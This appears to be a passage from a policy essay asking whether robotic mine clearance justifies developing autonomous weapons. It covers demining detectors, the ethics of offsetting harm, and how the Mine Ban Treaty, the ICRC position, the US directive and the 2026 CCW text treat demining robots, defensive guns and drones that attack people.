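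But MINEHOUND doesn't show what would happen if armies bought nothing. More than 10,000 have gone to military and humanitarian customers, according to Mönch's *Ground Penetrating Radar to be Deployed from UAS*, and from 2012 the US Army's humanitarian demining research programme supported HALO's trials. The military market is far larger than the humanitarian one. HALO had 12 HSTAMIDS sets in August 2006, while the US military had ordered more than 17,000 under a ten-year, $300 million contract reported by Defense Industry Daily. Without military customers, MINEHOUND might have cost far more or gone out of production.

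A third detector, ALIS, came from Tohoku University in Japan, which transferred the technology to a company that sells it for humanitarian use (Tohoku Techno Arch's *Success Stories*). Cambodian deminers were testing an upgraded version in 2024 (The Japan Times, 2024). Its inventor, Motoyuki Sato, has also supplied detectors to Ukraine and trained deminers there (Sato (2024), *Dual Sensor for Humanitarian Demining and its Application to Cluster Munition*). A civilian research grant of 13.8 million yen paid for work on adapting ALIS to Colombia, and Japan then decided to give detectors to the Colombian army's humanitarian demining team (Sato (2024), *Antenna Engineering for Humanitarian Demining Radar in Colombia*). ALIS also has some military connections, because Tohoku took part in a NATO science project on mine clearance (NATO's *Accelerating mine clearance in humanitarian demining operations*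 (2020)).

These detectors seem to need a large, reliable buyer. Armies have often been that buyer, but they don't have to be. Bruschini and colleagues explain that the European Commission could pay for research on prototypes but had no programme for turning a prototype into a product. They also mention a proposal for an international agency that would buy equipment and lease it to deminers, which nobody ever set up. Relying on armies also has a drawback. Military researchers in the 1990s assumed well-trained users with large budgets, and their methods worked better on big anti-tank mines than on the small ones that injure farmers.

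A bigger problem with the spin-off reply is that mine detectors, like satellite navigation, aren't weapons. An army that gave up autonomous weapons could still buy the same 17,000 sets. The reply would support the weapons only if clearance depended on a machine's ability to choose and attack a target, and none of these detectors relies on that ability.

### Totals, constraints and complaints

Even if clearance did depend on the weapons, people could reject the trade. Someone who judges by total lives saved and lost would accept it whenever it saved more lives than it took. This approach is more natural for governments than for individuals. Broome thinks a government planning for millions of people can't avoid some weighing of benefits against harms, although it also has duties of justice.

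Others hold that some killings are wrong no matter how many lives are saved. Broome uses the example of a surgeon who kills a hospital visitor and uses her organs to save five patients. Four more people survive than otherwise would have, but the surgeon has still done something terrible. John and colleagues give an example closer to an offset. Marvin burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety measures that prevent at least as many deaths elsewhere. His donation is admirable, but it doesn't make the arson any less wrong.

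Weapons don't always fit these examples. Broome accepts that people may do harm in self-defence, so a soldier who kills an invader isn't like the surgeon. The constraint applies to killings without that justification, such as an attack on a farmer whom the software mistakes for a fighter. Another difference is that Marvin means to burn the house, whereas a government may only be risking a mistake by its weapon, just as it risks people's lives whenever it builds a road.

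John and colleagues argue against drawing a line between Marvin's case and milder ones. If a donation can excuse a small wrong, and a bigger donation can always excuse a very slightly worse wrong, then enough small steps lead to excusing arson, and any stopping point along the way would be arbitrary. They conclude that offsets which help other people never make a wrong act permissible. The argument from small steps isn't decisive, because many real distinctions, such as the one between a hill and a mountain, have no exact boundary.

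In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity compare two boaters. Meg pollutes a river and takes the same amount of toxin out of it, so nobody downstream is in more danger. Greg pollutes the same river but takes toxin out of a different one. The total amount of toxin is unchanged, but people on the first river face a greater risk of poisoning and get nothing in return. A government that clears mines in one country and uses autonomous weapons in another is in Greg's position, because the clearance doesn't reduce the risk to the people its weapons endanger.

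Barry and Cullity think carbon offsets can be like Meg's extractor, even though offsetting changes who comes to harm. They compare it to shaking a bag of lottery balls just before someone draws the loser's number. The shake will probably change who loses, but it makes nobody more likely to lose. John and colleagues reply with the example of a mercenary who fires into the air above a crowd of civilians, then throws them her bulletproof vest. Nobody knows whom the bullets will hit or who will pick up the vest, so each person's risk may be no higher than before, but she has still acted appallingly. Luke Elson, a philosopher at the University of Reading who defends carbon offsets, argues that moving harm from some people to others need not be unjust and that nobody can avoid doing it. His argument is reasonable for the weather, since every car journey affects it unpredictably, but much less persuasive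 for a weapon that its owner has aimed at a particular country.

### A programme that saves 500 people a year

A small chance of disaster can outweigh a guaranteed benefit. In a made-up example, a robotics programme clears mines and also builds autonomous weapons. Its clearance robots certainly save 500 people a year. Its weapons add a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that kills 100,000 people, such as a war that begins by mistake. The expected death toll from the weapons is 1 per cent of 100,000, or 1,000 a year, which is twice the number of lives the robots save.

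| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected deaths a year | Lives saved minus expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | +400 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 0 |
| 1% | 1,000 | −500 |
| 2% | 2,000 | −1,500 |

The programme breaks even at 0.5 per cent, because 500 is 0.5 per cent of 100,000. Someone who thinks losing 100,000 people at once is worse than losing as many gradually, because a sudden loss can ruin a whole country, would set the limit lower.

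In most years the programme would look like a complete success. With a 1 per cent yearly risk of disaster, there is an 82 per cent chance that none will have happened after 20 years, and the programme's managers could then truthfully say that it had saved 10,000 people. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 40 per cent, and one disaster would kill as many people as the programme saves in 200 years.

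A good safety record is therefore weak evidence about which row of the table is right. It would take about 600 years without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident, from the record alone, that the annual risk was below 0.5 per cent. People would have to estimate the risk from near misses, tests and arguments about how rivals behave, and they would disagree. Suppose one expert estimates 0.1 per cent and another 2 per cent. If both are equally credible, the average is 1.05 per cent and the programme fails. If the lower estimate deserves 80 per cent of the weight, the average is 0.48 per cent and the programme just passes. The higher estimate largely determines the result unless there is good reason to discount it.

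Splitting the programme avoids much of this difficulty. If the clearance robots don't need the weapons, the government can keep the robots without the weapons and save all 500 people, without needing to know the probability of a disaster. If dropping the weapons would lose the clearance work some military funding, so that it saved only 400 people, then only 100 lives depend on keeping the two together, and the break-even risk falls to 0.1 per cent. If ten lives depend on it, the break-even risk is 0.01 per cent, or one disaster in 10,000 years.

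The weapons might also make a disaster less likely. If, by deterring invasion, they cut the yearly risk of a war that kills 100,000 people from 3 per cent to 2.5 per cent, they would prevent 500 expected deaths a year. This would be a much better argument for them than any based on mine clearance. But it depends on whether armed robots make rivals more cautious or more nervous, which is as hard to measure as the risk of disaster.

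The totals also don't show who bears the risk. Suppose the 500 people come from a population of five million living near minefields, and the disaster could strike anywhere in a region of 50 million that includes them. Clearance lowers the yearly risk of death for each person near the mines by 10 in 100,000, and the weapons raise everyone's by 2 in 100,000. People near the mines are better off overall and might sensibly vote for the programme. The other 45 million get only the added risk. Even at a probability of 0.1 per cent, when the programme saves far more people than it kills, they could still ask why they should accept any extra danger for it.

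### Whether clearance gives weapons a good name

Humanitarian work might also help an armed programme by making it look respectable. John and colleagues mention this worry about carbon offsets, which can make a polluting industry seem legitimate, but set it aside as separate from whether an offset excuses any harm. The two questions are separate for robots too, because pictures of a mine-clearing robot could win support for autonomous weapons even if the offset argument fails.

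Armies and deminers work together. The HALO Trust publicises its partnership with the US Army's demining research programme and says that demining protects American forces. It puts American government support at roughly $33 million in 2024, up from several million a year in the early 2000s. In 2015 the Army programme's technologies cleared 6.7 million square metres and removed or destroyed 31,038 mines and other explosives, according to *Humanitarian Demining Research and Development*.

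None of this shows that robotic mine clearance makes people more supportive of autonomous weapons. A reader may admire the Army programme, which produces equipment for finding and removing explosives, without changing their mind about armed drones. A proper test would randomly assign people to read either a report about a mine-clearing robot or an unrelated one, then ask both groups whether they support a ban on autonomous weapons. Reading about the robot could raise or lower support for a ban, since opponents of the weapons cite the same robots.

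It would make sense for charities to stop clearing mines only if the good publicity from clearance made a government much more likely to build the weapons. In the example above, the weapons cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, and clearance saves 500 expected lives a year. If the publicity made the government 10 percentage points more likely to build the weapons, it would cause 100 expected deaths a year. It would have to raise the chance by 50 points to cancel the benefit of clearance. A charity worried about a smaller effect could keep the Army's detectors but decline to appear in its advertising.

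## Rules that permit protective robots and restrict weapons

If the law can allow mine-clearing robots and ships' anti-missile guns while restricting drones that find and attack people, nobody has to accept the drones to keep the robots and guns. Four documents make distinctions of this kind. The Mine Ban Treaty binds the countries that have joined it. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, published a proposal in 2021. Members of the CCW, the UN convention under which governments discuss these weapons, agreed on a text in September 2026 that could later become a treaty.

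### A ban with no exception for defence

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, even in self-defence, so nobody has to decide whether a particular mine is defensive. The treaty applies to mines designed for a person to set off, which an expert can usually recognise from the fuse.

The treaty also helps deminers. Members may keep a small number of mines for training and for testing detectors, and they may not unduly restrict the supply of clearance equipment for humanitarian purposes. The treaty is a good model for anyone who wants life-saving robots without the weapons. Its main weakness is that Russia, China and the United States never joined and five countries near Russia have now left.

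The treaty does not cover ships' guns or most attack drones. But a drone built to land beside a path and explode when someone walks past might count as an anti-personnel mine, because its definition covers munitions designed to lie on or near the ground until a person's presence sets them off.

### The Red Cross's limits and the Pentagon's review

In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and any whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow the others within limits. For example, operators would have to supervise them, be able to switch them off, and use them only in a limited area where there are no civilians.

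A rule might also limit the weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles. A school that soldiers have turned into a barracks can be a lawful target, but it isn't military by nature, so a person would have to choose to attack it. Under this limit, a ship's gun could fire at missiles and crewed naval attack boats, but not at a fishing boat packed with explosives, even though the fishing boat may be just as dangerous.

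The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive bans no type of weapon, but it requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops use them. It exempts supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that attack only objects and protect a base or a crewed ship or vehicle from sudden or massed attacks.

A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, so it could apply to a gun that shoots down drones around a robot leading an assault. The directive does not cover mines or unarmed robots. A drone that selects and attacks people needs the full review, but officials could approve it. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

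### What the September 2026 text covers

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, examines the definition of lethal autonomous weapons that CCW members agreed on. The definition covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", must do so "in a way that results in loss of life", and must not need "intervention by a human being operating the system".

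An unarmed demining robot doesn't meet this definition on its own, but Sari points out that it might be a component of something that does. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that a weapon can work without, such as a weather station that sends forecasts to a missile battery. The chair said the new wording means the same thing, but Sari doubts it.

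An army's survey drone might send the positions of everything it photographs to a network, where an autonomous gun uses them to find targets. On Sari's reading, the drone could then be part of the weapon system. It would probably need a legal review, which an existing treaty requires its members to carry out for new weapons. This might inconvenience an army's demining unit but would hardly affect a charity whose drones aren't connected to any weapon.

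Missile defences can fall under the definition too. Before the group adopted the text, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. A Phalanx can sink a crewed speedboat, so the definition probably covers it even when it fires only at missiles. The definition probably doesn't cover the Centurion, which can engage only incoming projectiles, unless deaths from falling debris count.

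In den Bosch also explained how much choice a machine can have before it counts as autonomous. Soldiers who pick out a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves. But if they tell a drone to attack any tank it finds, the drone chooses targets within that class, and the definition still applies to it.

A weapon can meet the definition and still be legal. The text affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that can't comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). An anti-personnel drone could therefore be lawful if its users could keep it within the laws of war. ICRC (2026) asked the group in August to add a ban on targeting people, but the changes in the final week mostly weakened the text. Russia and the United States were among the states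 that insisted on changes, and the final version dropped references to design, development, predictability and ethics, Human Rights Watch reports.

The text also lost a rule about owning the weapons. The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), told states not to make, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. Like the Mine Ban Treaty, it let them keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch removed a later version of this paragraph the day before the group finished. He said some governments rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken their existing duties. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the removal, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026).

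The table applies all four documents to the same three machines.

| Document | Demining robot | Ship's anti-missile gun | Drone that selects and attacks people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | Allows it and protects its supply for humanitarian use | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it, unless it works as a mine |
| ICRC position, 2021 | Doesn't cover it | Allows it within limits | Bans it |
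| US directive, 2023 | Doesn't cover it | Allows it without senior review, if supervised | Allows it if senior officials approve |
| CCW text, September 2026 | Doesn't cover it, unless it is part of an armed system | Covers it if it can kill, but doesn't ban it | Covers it, but allows it if its use can comply with the laws of war |

None of the four bans the demining robot or the gun. They differ only on the drone, so governments can keep mine clearance and missile defence whatever they decide about weapons that attack people. The trade that the offset claim proposes is therefore legally unnecessary.

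These documents do much less to prevent arms races. None of them would limit a fleet of fast breaching robots, which attack nobody, or a missile shield that threatens a rival's ability to retaliate. Either could frighten a neighbour as much as attack drones do. A treaty to prevent such an arms race would probably have to limit how many of these machines a country owns or where it keeps them, as the 1972 treaty on missile defences did.

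### The November 2026 conference

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the September text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a new protocol to the convention. Their plan allowed 25 days of talks in 2027 and called for a draft that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). It specified no bans because negotiators would have built on the September text. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

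The conference agreed to less than either proposal. At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, negotiators announced that an expert group would "elaborate" an instrument and report back in 2028. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument. According to Jurist, governments will choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework once the drafting is finished.

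Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks went ahead informally. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records the position Russia had set out at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia considered existing law sufficient, saw big advantages in autonomous weapons, and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take.

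The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. China had committed itself to very little in September, when it said it wanted a mandate everyone could accept.

Supporters of binding rules outnumber opponents, but the published totals measure different things. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members ready to negotiate in August. By early September there were 70, a majority of the 128 members. During the conference the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In October 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, but a resolution is much easier to support than a treaty. None of these majorities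 could decide the outcome, because the CCW works by consensus.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The less favourable view is reasonable, because after more than ten years of discussion governments have a common definition, instructions to draft an instrument and a date for reporting back, but not the instrument itself.

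Critics point out that the same governments can block a treaty again in 2028. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the legal advocacy group Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that states wanting binding rules had softened their demands in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing.

They could also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did over mines. In 1996 CCW members tightened the rules on mines but didn't ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban, and they signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything Russia would accept, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out. It might still stop its members from buying such weapons.

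### Inspecting a robot whose payload and software can change

An inspector could recognise most demining robots on sight, because they carry a flail or a metal detector and no gun. It is harder to check whether their owner arms them after the inspector leaves. Suppose a country has 1,000 tracked robots with mine detectors, and a technician needs two hours to replace a detector with a gun. Fifty technicians could convert the whole fleet in 40 working hours, which could easily fall between monthly inspections. But the country would also need 1,000 guns and mounts, and inspectors could look for those.

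Software leaves much less evidence for inspectors to find. Suppose 1 per cent of a country's 10,000 attack drones carry a forbidden program that lets them choose people to attack. If inspectors could read the software on 300 drones picked at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding the program on at least one. The country could avoid detection by installing the program after the inspection, perhaps on every drone at once.

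Governments are also unlikely to show inspectors their software. Turkey told the CCW group in September that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. Turkey is a large exporter of drones and has commercial reasons for this, but any army would worry that an enemy who knew how its drones recognised targets could learn to fool them.

Records of attacks might work better than inspections of code. In 2013 Jürgen Altmann and his fellow campaigner Mark Gubrud proposed that weapons keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's command. The country using the weapon would quickly give outsiders a digital fingerprint of the record, which would let them detect later changes to it without revealing anything about the attack. If someone alleged that a machine had chosen the target, investigators could ask for the full record. This would help a government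 prove that a person gave the order, but not that the person had time to think about it. A government could also evade the system by leaving the recorder out of some of its drones.

The Mine Ban Treaty has worked without a permanent inspectorate. Members report their stockpiles every year, can ask one another for explanations, and can send a fact-finding mission if the answers don't satisfy them. Campaigners also publish an annual survey. A banned mine can stay in the ground for decades as evidence against whoever laid it, but a wound from an autonomous drone looks the same as one from a piloted drone. To tell which was used, investigators would need the drone's memory, intercepted messages or a witness from the unit that launched it.

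Mine clearance can largely avoid this difficulty. Under all four documents, the rules on weapons do not apply to a robot if it is unarmed and no weapon depends on it, so inspectors don't have to predict what its owner might turn it into. Inspectors would have the most trouble distinguishing a piloted attack drone from an autonomous one, because the two can be physically identical.

### Cheating, self-defence and existing law

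Opponents of a ban worry that other countries would cheat, and there is a serious precedent for this. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Tom Simpson argues that a country should give up a weapon only if its enemies do the same, and his argument is most persuasive when nobody can check whether they have.

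How much an army gains by breaking the rules depends on which weapons the rules still allow its opponents. Under the ICRC's proposal, a law-abiding army could still use autonomous interceptors, autonomous drones that attack tanks, and piloted drones against infantry. The rule-breaker's main advantage would be drones that keep attacking soldiers after jamming has cut the radio link, which could matter a great deal on a front like Ukraine's. Defenders could reduce that advantage by controlling their own drones through fibre-optic cables, which both armies in Ukraine already use. Jamming doesn't affect the cables, but they limit a drone's range and can snag or break.

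The self-defence argument is that a small country facing a large army may not have enough soldiers to pilot its drones, and that losing the war could kill more people than the drones' mistakes. The countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty reasoned similarly. One reply is that the invader would have autonomous drones too, and a larger country can usually build more of them. A ban that both sides obeyed might therefore help the smaller one. If the invader ignored the ban, the smaller country would be at a disadvantage for obeying it, and no treaty can remove that risk.

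A different objection is that the laws of war already deal with the problem. Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* that commanders have to judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. She wrote that a machine can't make that moral judgement, so existing law rules out handing the decision to an unpredictable machine. She also thought that well-designed automation under human control could help armies obey the law.

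Russia also thinks existing law is enough, but it cites this to defend autonomous weapons, while McKendrick thinks the law already forbids the worst of them. Governments that agree no new law is needed may therefore disagree about what current law allows, which is a good reason to put its limits in writing. If McKendrick is right, a treaty confirming that the worst autonomous weapons are illegal would restrict a law-abiding army very little.

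In his evidence to the British inquiry, Walsh cited chemical weapons as a precedent, because governments had banned their use in war in 1925 but still wrote a stronger convention in 1993. He also argued that the laws of war don't deal with the spread of weapons to other countries and to terrorists. He was confident that Britain would use AI responsibly with or without new rules. He worried more about others, whom he thought Britain could influence as a major arms exporter. This argument applies better to countries that buy their weapons than to Russia, which makes its own. Walsh suggested starting where agreement might be easiest, with autonomous weapons that attack people and those that carry nuclear warheads.
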